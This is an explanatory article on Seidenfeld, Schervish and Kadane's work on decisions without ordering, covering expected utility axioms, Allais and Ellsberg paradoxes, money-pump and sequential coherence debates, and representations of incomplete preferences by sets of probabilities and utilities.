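# Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's "Decisions without Ordering": rational choice with incomplete preferences

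## The axioms of expected utility and the dispute over them before 1988

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses without knowing how things will turn out. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the largest sum. The theory rests on a few axioms about preference, one of which is that the agent can rank any two options. *Decisions Without Ordering*, by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, examines what remains of the theory without that axiom. The paper appeared in 1990 and again in a 1999 selection of their papers. By 1990, economists, statisticians and philosophers had been arguing for decades over which axioms a rational agent could break.

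### Three axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known axioms in the 1940s. Their options are lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a known probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the axioms roughly as follows.

Ordering combines two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered a week in Cardiff or a week in Bangkok, she prefers Cardiff, prefers Bangkok, or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

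Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then for any third option C and any probability p, a lottery that yields B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom, excludes infinite gaps in value. If the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a small chance of death, even though they feel that no such chance is worth $10.

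Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Lotteries also provide a way to measure utility. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If Amsterdam instead has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4.

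The theorem takes the probabilities as given. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has no official odds on the weather, only her own opinion of it. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 covers her case by deriving both a unique probability function and a utility function from a longer list of axioms. The first axiom is ordering. The second, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of independence. It says that when two acts have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome makes no difference to the preference between them. Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, so the claim that a rational agent's preferences must satisfy them needs a separate argument.

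### Incomparable or indifferent

Completeness has always been the hardest axiom to defend, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about it themselves. The case for it depends largely on what a preference is. If preference is equated with choice, as some economists do, completeness follows because the agent must end up choosing something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may have no judgement about some pairs of options. The encyclopedia's example is a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but doesn't require her to have one on every question. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, still require that she be able to fill the gaps without violating the other axioms.

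Suppose a donor prefers neither the literacy programme nor the health programme to the other. She might be indifferent between them, or she might have no view. Improving one programme slightly will show which. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a version of an option a "sweetening" if it is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Suppose the literacy programme also gives each new reader a book, and the donor prefers this version to the original. If she was indifferent between the original programme and the health programme, then by transitivity she must prefer literacy with the book to health. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent. The two programmes are incomparable for her, so her preferences are incomplete.

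### Allais, Ellsberg and two ways out

Independence came under attack from a different side. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that many sensible people make and that no expected utility maximizer can make. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one ticket from a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
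| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is certain, and L3 to L4 because they risk getting nothing either way. But L1 and L2 have the same payoff on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. On tickets 1–34, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4. Preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse.

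In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg posed a similar problem with unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Within each pair, both bets pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, so under the sure-thing principle that case should not affect the choice, and anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability for black fits both of the common preferences, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

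These patterns violate the axiom only if choice reveals preference, an assumption that Seidenfeld (1988) spells out in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*. A person who takes the bet on red may prefer it to the bet on black, in which case she has violated independence. But she may instead find the two incomparable and take red because she has to take something, in which case she has violated completeness.

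A 1988 *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy* divides the proposed revisions in the same way. One group gives up the independence axiom. Seidenfeld's list of this group includes Paul Samuelson in 1950, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with prospect theory, the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen. In Machina's theory, an agent still ranks every lottery, but not necessarily by a weighted average of utilities.

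The other camp weakens ordering. In the 1950s the statistician I. J. Good worked with probability judgements that rank events only partly, and from 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi represented an agent's uncertainty by a set of probability functions, an approach now commonly called imprecise probabilities. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory for preferences with gaps. He found completeness, unlike the other axioms, doubtful even as an ideal. In his theory, if the agent prefers A to B, then A has the higher utility, but a higher utility for A does not imply that the agent prefers it. Continuity is harder to handle without completeness, and one of his theorems was false as stated. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) rescued it by strengthening the Archimedean assumption or, alternatively,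 by restricting the theorem to preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions.

Not everyone wanted a revision. The economist Peter Hammond, who replied to Seidenfeld in the same issue, opposed any weakening of the theory.

### Losing for sure

Allais and Ellsberg show how people choose, but a defender of the axioms can answer that people are often irrational. A better test would be whether breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off by her own standards, and two such tests were already in use.

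A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. Someone who pays 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not, spends 1.2 and collects 1 either way.

A money pump instead uses a series of choices that leaves an agent with something worse, by her own preferences, than she could have had, even though she can foresee the whole series. Gustafsson's example is an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract, so after three swaps the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

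An academic who looks ahead can escape this version by taking the first swap and refusing the second, so Gustafsson puts the payment first. The dean offers the full professorship, which the academic already holds, for a small fee. If she declines, he offers the associate post, and if she declines that, the assistant post. She reasons by backward induction, starting from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post over the full one. Knowing this, she would take the associate post at the second offer. She therefore pays the fee at the first, though she could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. The argument targets cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. It does not target gaps in her preferences, which are a different fault, if they are a fault at all.

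Arguments of this kind involve sequences of choices, which can be drawn as a decision tree. At a decision node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node an event determines the branch, and the payoffs are at the tips. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives the example of a walker who can take a waterproof (utility 10 if it rains, 15 if it stays dry) or leave it at home (5 if it rains, 20 if it stays dry). Before choosing, he can buy a newspaper with the forecast, which lowers his utility by 1.

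He can choose in two ways. In normal form, he lists every complete plan and picks one before anything happens. Two of the six plans omit the newspaper and four include it, since he can respond to each of two forecasts in two ways. In extensive form, he decides about the newspaper now and about the waterproof only when he reaches that choice. Both methods lead to the same behaviour if he maximizes expected utility. Huntley and Troffaes, citing Seidenfeld and Machina among others, note that the methods can lead to different behaviour if he doesn't maximize it. An agent can then make a plan and later have reason to abandon it.

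### Two bets and two rules

A small example shows how the two camps differ. Bet A pays 1 if some event E happens and 0 otherwise. Bet B pays 1 if E does not happen and 0 if it does. The agent has little evidence about E, and her probabilities for it range from 0.25 to 0.75. The expected utility of each bet therefore also ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, but B's falls as A's rises, so B is worth 0.75 when A is worth 0.25.

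Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set of probabilities and chooses the option with the highest minimum. A and B tie because both have a minimum of 0.25. The tie is true indifference, because adding 0.1 to A raises its minimum to 0.35, which beats B. The ranking is complete but violates independence. If a fair coin decides between A and B, the agent has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the probability of E, so the rule ranks the toss well above either bet. Since A and B tie, independence requires a toss between A and B to tie with a toss between A and A, which is just A.

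E-admissibility, Levi's rule, lets the agent choose an option only if it maximizes expected utility, among the options available, for at least one probability in her set. Bet A is best at probabilities above 0.5 and bet B at probabilities below 0.5, so she may choose either. Adding 0.1 to A leaves B permissible, because at a probability of 0.25 A is then worth 0.35 and B is worth 0.75. The bonus would have to exceed 0.5 to make A better at every probability in the set. Since the small bonus does not rule out B, A and B are incomparable by the sweetening test rather than tied.

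*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) adds a third option to these same bets, which pays 0.4 for sure. Γ-maximin selects this option because its minimum expected value is the highest. E-admissibility excludes it because at every probability either A or B has an expected value of at least 0.5.

Both rules allow Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Under Γ-maximin the agent must bet on red rather than black (a minimum of 1/3 against 0) and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). Under E-admissibility all four bets are permissible, so she may choose as Ellsberg's subjects did without preferring either bet in either pair. Allais's lotteries have known probabilities, so any indeterminacy there would have to be in her utilities for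 money.

A Dutch book argument cannot settle the choice between the rules either. Schervish and colleagues count a bet as favourable if an agent choosing between it and no bet may choose only the bet. They prove that, under either rule, no finite collection of favourable bets can add up to a sure loss. If the bets together lose in every state, their total expected utility is negative at every probability in the agent's set, so at any such probability at least one of the bets has negative expected utility. Neither rule counts a bet as favourable if its expected utility is negative at some probability in the set.

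### Three authors at Carnegie Mellon

Seidenfeld came to the problem as Levi's doctoral student at Columbia. In an interview with Augustin, Cozman and Wheeler (2022), in *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he dates his collaboration with Kadane and Schervish to 1979, when Kadane, then head of statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a graduate seminar on Bruno de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*. By about the fourth week only the three of them were still attending. Schervish had just joined the department, and Seidenfeld was teaching philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh. From 1981 to 1985 Seidenfeld was at Washington University in St Louis, where he and McClennen argued at length about sequential decisions and never agreed. He returned to Pittsburgh in 1985 as a founding member of Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department.

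Seidenfeld's 1988 article and the joint 1990 paper address two questions that the Dutch book argument leaves open. The first is whether an agent who gives up independence and an agent who gives up ordering do equally well over a sequence of choices. The second is what happens to probability and utility if ordering is the axiom given up.

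## 1988 to 2010: the argument that independence must stay

Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that giving up independence is worse than giving up ordering. He held that an agent who ranks every option but violates independence becomes incoherent when she makes choices in sequence, while an agent who follows Levi's rule does not. According to the *Editors' Note*, he cleared only "one specific proposal (Isaac Levi's)" for abandoning ordering. Kadane and colleagues similarly claimed in 1990 that independence is necessary to prevent "a form of Dutch Book in sequential problems", but their abstract does not claim that every agent with incomplete preferences is safe from money pumps.

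### Paying to limit one's own choices

*Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (Rabinowicz 1995), a Swedish-language reconstruction of the dispute, starts from an agent with Allais's preferences. She prefers a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a wheel has an 11% chance of stopping on green. If it does, she chooses between the sure million and the gamble on $5 million. If it doesn't, she gets nothing. Before the spin, a plan to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million and a plan to take the million gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, so she plans to gamble. But if the wheel stops on green, she prefers the sure million and takes it.

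Changing her mind can cost her money. Rabinowicz adds an option at the start that pays $1,000,010 if the wheel stops on green and $10 if it doesn't. An agent who trusts her own plan turns this option down, then changes her mind and ends up $10 poorer than if she had accepted it, wherever the wheel stops.

She avoids that loss if she predicts by backward induction that she would take the million. She then drops the plan to gamble, because she would not carry it out, and accepts the alternative with the extra $10. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, but it can also lose her money. Suppose the alternative is instead a 10% chance of $5 million, less a small fee. The plan to gamble would give her the same chances for free, but she pays the fee to remove her own later choice. Her defence is that a plan she would not finish was never really open to her. Seidenfeld accepted this defence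 and argued that the fault lay elsewhere.

### Swapping equals

His requirement, sequential coherence, is that an agent's choices in a decision tree should stay the same when an option at a later choice point is replaced with another that she is indifferent to there. If her preferences satisfy ordering but violate independence, and she foresees her later choices by backward induction, then replacing the option she would take later with one she will regard as equally good when she gets there can change her first choice.

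An example with two bets, A on E and B against E, shows how. It is based on the numbers of Schervish and colleagues and is not Seidenfeld's own decision tree. The agent uses Γ-maximin, and her probabilities for E again range from 0.25 to 0.75. She can take a sure 0.4 now or wait for the toss of a fair coin. After heads she will choose between A and a sure 0.1, and after tails between B and a sure 0.1.

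After the toss, either bet has a minimum expected utility of 0.25, which is more than 0.1, so she knows she will take A on heads and B on tails. Before the toss, that plan is a coin toss between A and B, which she values at 0.5, so she refuses the 0.4.

If a sure 0.25 replaced each of the bets A and B, she would be indifferent to either replacement after the toss, because Γ-maximin values each bet at 0.25. But at the start, a plan that pays 0.25 on both heads and tails is worth only 0.25, so she takes the 0.4.

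Rabinowicz makes the same switch with the Allais agent. In one branch of his decision tree, her later options include the gamble, less a small fee, but not the sure million. She enters that branch. A sum of perhaps $600,000 or $700,000 is worth as much to her as the gamble, but if that sum replaces the gamble, she does not enter the branch, because an 11% chance of that sum is clearly worse than an 11% chance of a million.

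Schervish and colleagues proved that Γ-maximin avoids an ordinary, one-shot Dutch book, so a test without sequential choices would miss this problem. It appears only when the agent has one choice before the coin toss and another after it.

An agent who uses E-admissibility also refuses the 0.4 in the original tree and takes it after the swap. The difference is that she never regarded the swap as neutral. A sure 0.25 has the same expected utility as A only at the lowest probability of E in her set. If the sure payment rises to 0.3, she may still choose A, so by the sweetening test she was not indifferent. She is indifferent between A and another option only if both have the same expected utility at every probability in her set. Replacing A with such an option leaves the expected utility of the whole plan unchanged at every probability, so her first choice can't change.

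E-admissibility satisfies sequential coherence, but partly because it treats so few options as equal. Sequential coherence concerns only indifference, so an agent can satisfy it and still pay for something she could have had for free, because her preferences are incomplete.

### Hammond's stricter conditions

Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, opposed giving up either axiom. He had support from a theorem he published the same year in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, about a rule that marks the acceptable options at every choice point of every possible decision tree. The theorem relies mainly on two conditions. First, the rule must treat a choice point the same way whether it stands alone or comes at the end of a longer tree. Second, only consequences may matter, so a tree must lead to the same results as a flat list of everything the agent could obtain from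 it.

Independence follows. Suppose chance leads the agent either to a choice between X and Y or straight to Z. If she takes X when she faces only X and Y, she must also take it when chance leads her to that choice. So when the same options are presented as a single choice between lotteries, she must choose the lottery between X and Z rather than the lottery between Y and Z with the same odds.

Ordering follows as well, and bets A and B show why Levi's agent fails Hammond's conditions. If she is offered A, A plus 0.1, and B in one list, she may choose B but not A, because A plus 0.1 is better than A at every probability. If she is instead offered A plus 0.1 first, and then a choice between A and B if she declines, she must be free to decline, or she could never reach B. Once she has declined, she may choose A, as she may whenever A and B are her only options. She can therefore end up with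 A when the options come in two stages, but not when they come in one list.

Levi's agent and the Γ-maximin agent both violate Hammond's conditions, so the conditions don't give Seidenfeld what he wanted, a reasonable condition that separates the two. Still, Levi's agent can't just dismiss the two-stage tree, because later money pumps against incompleteness use the same pattern, in which an agent turns down A plus 0.1 and then ends up with A.

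### McClennen's two objections

In *Ordering and Independence* (1988), McClennen defended agents who violate independence. He objected that sequential coherence begs the question. Independence implies that swapping equally valued options at a chance node does not change a plan's value. Someone who rejects this has no obvious reason to accept the same swap at a choice node.

He also offered an alternative to foresight, called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan for the whole tree and then carries it out. With Allais's preferences, she plans to gamble on the $5 million, and she does so when the wheel stops on green. She doesn't need to pay anyone to remove the sure million. Seidenfeld's argument doesn't apply to her, because it predicts her later choices only from her preferences among the options she will then have, while her choices also depend on her plan.

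Sophisticated agents reject reduction to normal form, the principle that a plan is acceptable in a decision tree exactly when it would be acceptable as a single choice made at the start. Resolute agents reject separability, the principle that preferences at a choice point do not depend on the path that led there. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposed a "wise choice" that requires neither principle in general. A wise agent predicts what she will do later but can also adjust her preferences to a plan she has adopted.

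### A disputed proof

In *Rejoinder*, Seidenfeld (1988) offered a proof in reply to the charge of begging the question. He argued that sequential coherence follows from ordering, backward induction, and preferences that remain stable as the agent moves through the decision tree, all of which a sophisticated agent already accepts.

The proof compares two plans that differ only at one choice point, and the agent is indifferent between the options they select there. Suppose that at the start she can choose either plan or something worse than both. At the later choice point, either option is acceptable. Since the plans are otherwise identical, Seidenfeld reasoned that both are acceptable at the start and the worse alternative is not. By ordering, she is indifferent between two plans that are acceptable in the same decision. Indifference is transitive, so she remains indifferent after any number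 of swaps of this kind between indifferent options. Ordering then implies that whenever one plan in the resulting group is acceptable, they all are.

Rabinowicz thought the proof failed at its first step. His counterexample uses Allais's preferences, but the numbers are easier with the coin. Suppose heads leads to a choice between A and a sure 0.25, tails leads to B, and the agent can take a sure 0.1 at the start instead. After heads, she is indifferent between A and the sure 0.25. At the start, however, only the plan to take A is acceptable. It is worth 0.5, while the plan to take the sure 0.25 is worth only 0.25, its value when E has a probability of 0.75 and B is therefore also worth 0.25.

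This assumes that she will stick to a plan as long as she gains nothing by departing from it. Seidenfeld seems not to have accepted the assumption, so Rabinowicz tried two others. The first is that she regards her later choice as a matter of chance, with either option equally likely. Then she can't count on completing either plan, and all she can decide at the start is to wait for the coin toss. Neither plan is therefore acceptable, and the first step fails again.

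Or perhaps a plan counts as open to her if she might complete it. She should then value each plan by what is likely to happen if she starts it. After heads she has an even chance of ending up with A or with the sure 0.25, so both plans have a minimum expected utility of 0.375, and the first step works. But ordering no longer looks reasonable, because a plan's place in her ranking can depend on an option it doesn't include. If someone removes A from the choice after heads, the value of the plan to take the sure 0.25 drops from 0.375 to 0.25. With a sure 0.3 on offer at the start, that plan is acceptable only while A is available.

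Rabinowicz published an English paper under the same title in 1997, and Seidenfeld replied in 2000 with *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*. In it, he considered an agent who is indifferent between lotteries *a* and *b* but strictly prefers an even chance of *b* or a third lottery to an even chance of *a* or that third lottery. He argued that if she reasons by backward induction, she can't remain indifferent between *a* and *b* at certain choice points. The proof covers only stable preferences, so it would then not apply to Rabinowicz's agent.

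Rabinowicz (2000) responded in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* by clarifying what stability means. Seidenfeld replied again in the same journal issue, breaking independence down into a series of connections between preferences. The axiom connects an agent's present preferences between "called-off" acts, which take effect only if some chance event occurs, with her present preferences between the same acts without the condition. If she doesn't care about the chance event for its own sake, those preferences should match what she now prefers on the supposition that the event occurs. If her preferences are stable, they should also match what she will prefer when it does occur. Seidenfeld used a violation of independence to construct two called-off acts that are both acceptable in one sequential decision, although the agent strictly prefers one of them.

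The argument depends largely on what it means to break a tie. Suppose the agent takes A after heads because her earlier plan called for it. Her plan may have made her prefer A, in which case her preferences have changed. Or she may still regard A and the sure 0.25 as equal and be using her plan to pick between them, as she might have used a coin. People often break ties this way, and it hardly seems irrational. Seidenfeld's proof is therefore not enough to show that every sophisticated agent who violates independence is irrational.

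### What a tie is worth

Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, concluded that the critical issue had always been how to model these ties, where the agent must later choose between branches she is indifferent between. Steele found Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than its critics had supposed, though she also considered how one might resist it. The coin example illustrates the issue if the sure 0.4 is again available at the start and both A and the sure 0.25 are available after heads. If the agent expects to take A, waiting is worth 0.5 and she waits. If she expects to choose at random, waiting is worth 0.375 and she takes the 0.4. Her first choice therefore depends on how she expects to make a later choice between options she will be indifferent between.

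Steele separately criticized Hammond's argument for the axioms and replaced it with one that resembles a Dutch book spread over time. She thinks Seidenfeld's argument is most useful to people who deny that this kind of sure loss matters.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gave an argument that needs no ties. It uses the hundred-ticket version of Allais's lotteries. People who prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4 should be willing to pay some small amount, say a dollar, to get the lottery they prefer in each pair. A fair coin decides which pair the agent faces, and she pays a dollar for L2 on heads or a dollar for L3 on tails. Before the toss, this gives her a 50% chance of $2,400, a 16.5% chance of $2,500 and a 33.5% chance of nothing, less a dollar in every case. Taking L1 on heads and L4 on tails would have given her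 the same chances for free.

She can repeat the defence that she would never have carried out that other plan. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if she can follow it intentionally, and only her own preferences keep her from following it. His argument covers both Allais's and Ellsberg's patterns. But he says that the forms of independence strong enough to yield expected utility theory need notably stronger assumptions.

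### The dispute in 2026

The question came up again on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) took from Hammond the claim that independence follows if an agent carries out her plans and, at each choice point, considers only what is still possible. Kendiukhov proposed giving up the second condition in favour of resolute choice. The post originally added that sophisticated agents, like resolute ones, are immune to money pumps.

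The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in a comment that this is wrong on the usual definition of a money pump. The Allais agent who knowingly pays a fee to remove her own later choice fits that definition. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note to the post. The correction helps Seidenfeld's side, because the case against sophisticated agents doesn't have to rest on his disputed proof. It also makes resolute choice the more attractive option for anyone who rejects independence.

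Thornley also challenged that, drawing on *Money-Pump Arguments*. At the moment of choice, a resolute agent either acts against her preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them to fit the plan, which does not defend her original preferences. Kendiukhov answered that an agent can have a single, unchanging preference about the whole course of events, such as for the highest long-run growth of her wealth. Another commenter doubted that this example violates independence, since an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would apparently make the same choices. Kendiukhov disputed that.

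Even if someone finds a better example, such an agent has to let things that can no longer happen affect what she does. She takes a sure $1 million over the gamble on $5 million when no spin of the wheel comes first. But if she is offered the same options after the wheel has stopped on green, she takes the gamble because of what she would have received had it stopped somewhere else.

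## 1989 to 2010: what an agent with incomplete preferences looks like

One probability function and one utility function cannot describe an agent who gives up ordering but keeps independence. In 1990, Kadane and colleagues showed that her preferences yield a set of probabilities if we already know her utilities, and a set of lexicographic utilities if we already know her probabilities.

### From preferences to probabilities

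Suppose the agent prefers each of the earlier bets, A on E and B against E, to any sure amount below 0.25. Her preferences about A rule out every probability of E below 0.25, because at such a probability A would be worth less than some sure amount that she turns down. Her preferences about B likewise rule out every probability of E above 0.75. If she has no other preferences that bear on E, the probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 remain.

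Each new preference can only remove probabilities, and every probability that remains gives the preferred gamble the higher expected utility. If she can rank every pair of gambles and the Archimedean axiom holds, only one probability remains and she is an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

### Lists of utilities

A lexicographic utility is a list of numbers, and the agent compares two lists as a dictionary orders words. She compares the first numbers, and goes on to the second only if the first are equal. Someone who thinks that no chance of death is worth $10 might compare options first by the probability of survival and then by money. No single scale can reproduce her preferences, because if survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the $10 adds anything, then some chance of death is small enough for the $10 to outweigh it.

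Without the Archimedean axiom, an agent can have lexicographic preferences. These are hard to rule out if preferences can be incomplete. In an example from *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995), an agent ranks three prizes as worst, middle and best, but has no preference between the middle prize and any lottery over the other two. She could complete her preferences by giving the middle prize a utility of 0.5, or by ranking it below every lottery with any chance of the best prize. The second ranking satisfies independence too, but only a lexicographic utility can represent it.

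Seidenfeld and colleagues note that preferences without the Archimedean axiom are easy to extend to a complete ranking when each lottery has finitely many prizes, even if there are infinitely many prizes in all. The lexicographic utility then follows from a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954.

### The 1995 axioms

The 1995 paper restores a weaker form of the Archimedean axiom and derives probabilities and utilities together. Its options are "horse lotteries", which Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. A horse lottery assigns an ordinary lottery to each state of the world. For example, one might give a 50–50 chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10 if they lose. The three axioms are as follows.

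1. Strict preference is a strict partial order. It is transitive, and the agent prefers no option to itself.
2. Independence holds, stated for strict preference.
3. Preferences carry over to limits in a weakened form. Suppose one sequence of lotteries converges to G and another to H, and she prefers each lottery in the second sequence to its counterpart in the first. Then anything better than H is better than G, and anything worse than G is worse than H.

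The usual Archimedean axiom would be too strong. It would require the agent with three prizes to prefer the middle one to some lottery over the best and the worst, and she has no such preference. Yet a set of ordinary utility functions reproduces her preferences. The set contains every function that gives the worst prize 0, the best prize 1 and the middle prize a number strictly between them.

Because the first axiom mentions only strict preference, the paper defines indifference separately. An agent is indifferent between two options if replacing either with the other in any mixture does not change how the agent ranks that mixture against other options. This condition is much stricter than having no preference between the two, so an agent with incomplete preferences treats few options as equal.

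The proof fills the gaps in the agent's preferences one lottery at a time. It first adds artificial best and worst options, worth 1 and 0. The agent already prefers some mixtures of these two options to a given lottery, and prefers the lottery to some others, which leaves an interval of possible utilities for the lottery. The proof assigns the lottery a number from this interval, avoiding an endpoint if using it would contradict a strict preference, and treats the agent as indifferent between the lottery and the mixture with that utility. It then adds whatever preferences follow by the axioms and moves to the next lottery. Earlier choices may narrow the next interval, but the axioms ensure that it is never empty.

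When the procedure ends, every lottery has a utility. Other choices along the way would have led to other complete rankings, and the set of all utilities the procedure can reach represents the agent. Unlike the single utility in Aumann's theory, the set also shows where she lacks a preference. If two utilities in the set rank a pair of options in opposite ways, she has no preference between them.

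For lotteries with infinitely many prizes, however, a utility from the procedure may give two options equal scores even though the agent prefers one of them, unless all her preferences follow from countably many of them. Different sets of utilities can also generate the same preferences, so the theorem identifies the largest set, and preferences between pairs of options don't always reveal which set an agent has in mind.

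These utilities also don't yet separate the agent's beliefs from her values. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if E happens is worth 0.25 to her, and a ticket that pays 1 if E doesn't happen is worth 0.75. She may think E has a probability of 0.25 and value money equally either way, or she may think E has a probability of 0.5 and value money three times as much if E doesn't happen. Seidenfeld and colleagues add two more axioms to separate beliefs from values, which yield probabilities paired with utilities that are almost the same in every state.

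The "almost" reflects a difficulty peculiar to incomplete preferences. Duarte (2026) also encounters it in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, which extends the framework to outcomes described by quantum theory. He notes that an agent's preferences as a whole may treat prizes alike in every state while some of the utilities that represent them do not, so he has to impose the condition on the utilities directly.

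### Two Bayesians

In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a theorem that shows where such utilities come from. Suppose two people each maximize expected utility and differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree on the order of at least one pair of prizes. They want to act together, so they look for a probability and a utility that respect every strict preference they share. The only combinations that qualify are the first person's own probability and utility and the second person's own, so no compromise between them is possible.

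An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Anna and Ben both like Cardiff best (utility 1) and Amsterdam least (utility 0). Anna gives E a probability of 0.25 and Bangkok a utility of 0.25. Ben gives both 0.75. The obvious compromise is 0.5 for both. Now they compare two options, in which a chance of Cardiff means Amsterdam otherwise:

| | If E happens | If E does not happen | Anna | Ben | Compromise |
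|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Bangkok | 20% chance of Cardiff | 0.2125 | 0.6125 | 0.35 |
| Option 2 | 80% chance of Cardiff | Amsterdam | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anna and Ben both prefer option 1, and the compromise prefers option 2.

Other numbers would not help. To respect every shared preference, a complete ranking must assign each option a weighted average of Anna's and Ben's expected utilities. With equal weights, "Bangkok if E happens, otherwise Amsterdam" is worth 0.3125, halfway between Anna's 0.0625 and Ben's 0.5625. But a single agent who gives E a probability of 0.5 and Bangkok a utility of 0.5 values it at 0.25. In general, if the weights are w and 1 − w, the gap between these two values is w(1 − w) times the difference in Anna's and Ben's probabilities times the difference in their utilities. The gap is zero only if Anna or Ben gets all the weight, or if they agree on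 the probability of E or the utility of Bangkok.

The average does correspond to someone who thinks E is as likely as not and values Bangkok at 0.625 if E happens and 0.375 if it doesn't. Anna and Ben would each find that odd, since neither thinks E affects how nice Bangkok is. A 1991 sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, allows values to depend on the state in this way, provided the utilities are still identifiable, but finds that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

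A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. The set of utilities over horse lotteries in the 1995 theorem is convex, but the set of probability and utility pairs that represents Anna and Ben's shared preferences is not, because it has only two members. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore could not use the field's standard method of proof, which relies on convexity, and had to extend preferences step by step.

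The theorem is also one of the better arguments for incomplete preferences. A couple or committee that wants to respect its members' unanimous preferences must either let one member decide everything or leave some options unranked. According to Seidenfeld's faculty profile at Carnegie Mellon University, the joint work aims for a single standard for individuals and cooperative groups, which strict Bayesian theory cannot provide.

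### Three options at once

So far the agent has compared options in pairs. Under E-admissibility, these comparisons are not enough to determine which options she may choose from a menu. They would be enough if her preferences were complete, because the best option on a menu would then be the one that no other option beats.

When bets A and B are both available, E-admissibility excludes option C, a sure 0.4. But the agent may choose C when the only alternative is A, because A is worth only 0.25 if the probability of E is 0.25, or when the only alternative is B, because B is worth only 0.25 if that probability is 0.75. So we can't infer from her choices between pairs that she must reject C when all three are available.

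A rival rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some single alternative is better at every probability in the set. It keeps C, and it needs only pairwise preferences. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, explain the difference in terms of "and" and "or". Pairwise preferences can express that the agent prefers one option to another *and* a third to a fourth. They can't express her judgment when she rejects C, which is that A is better than C *or* B is better than C, without judging which. De Bock and de Cooman had worked with pairwise models for years, and write that they came to agree with Seidenfeld that such models are too weak.

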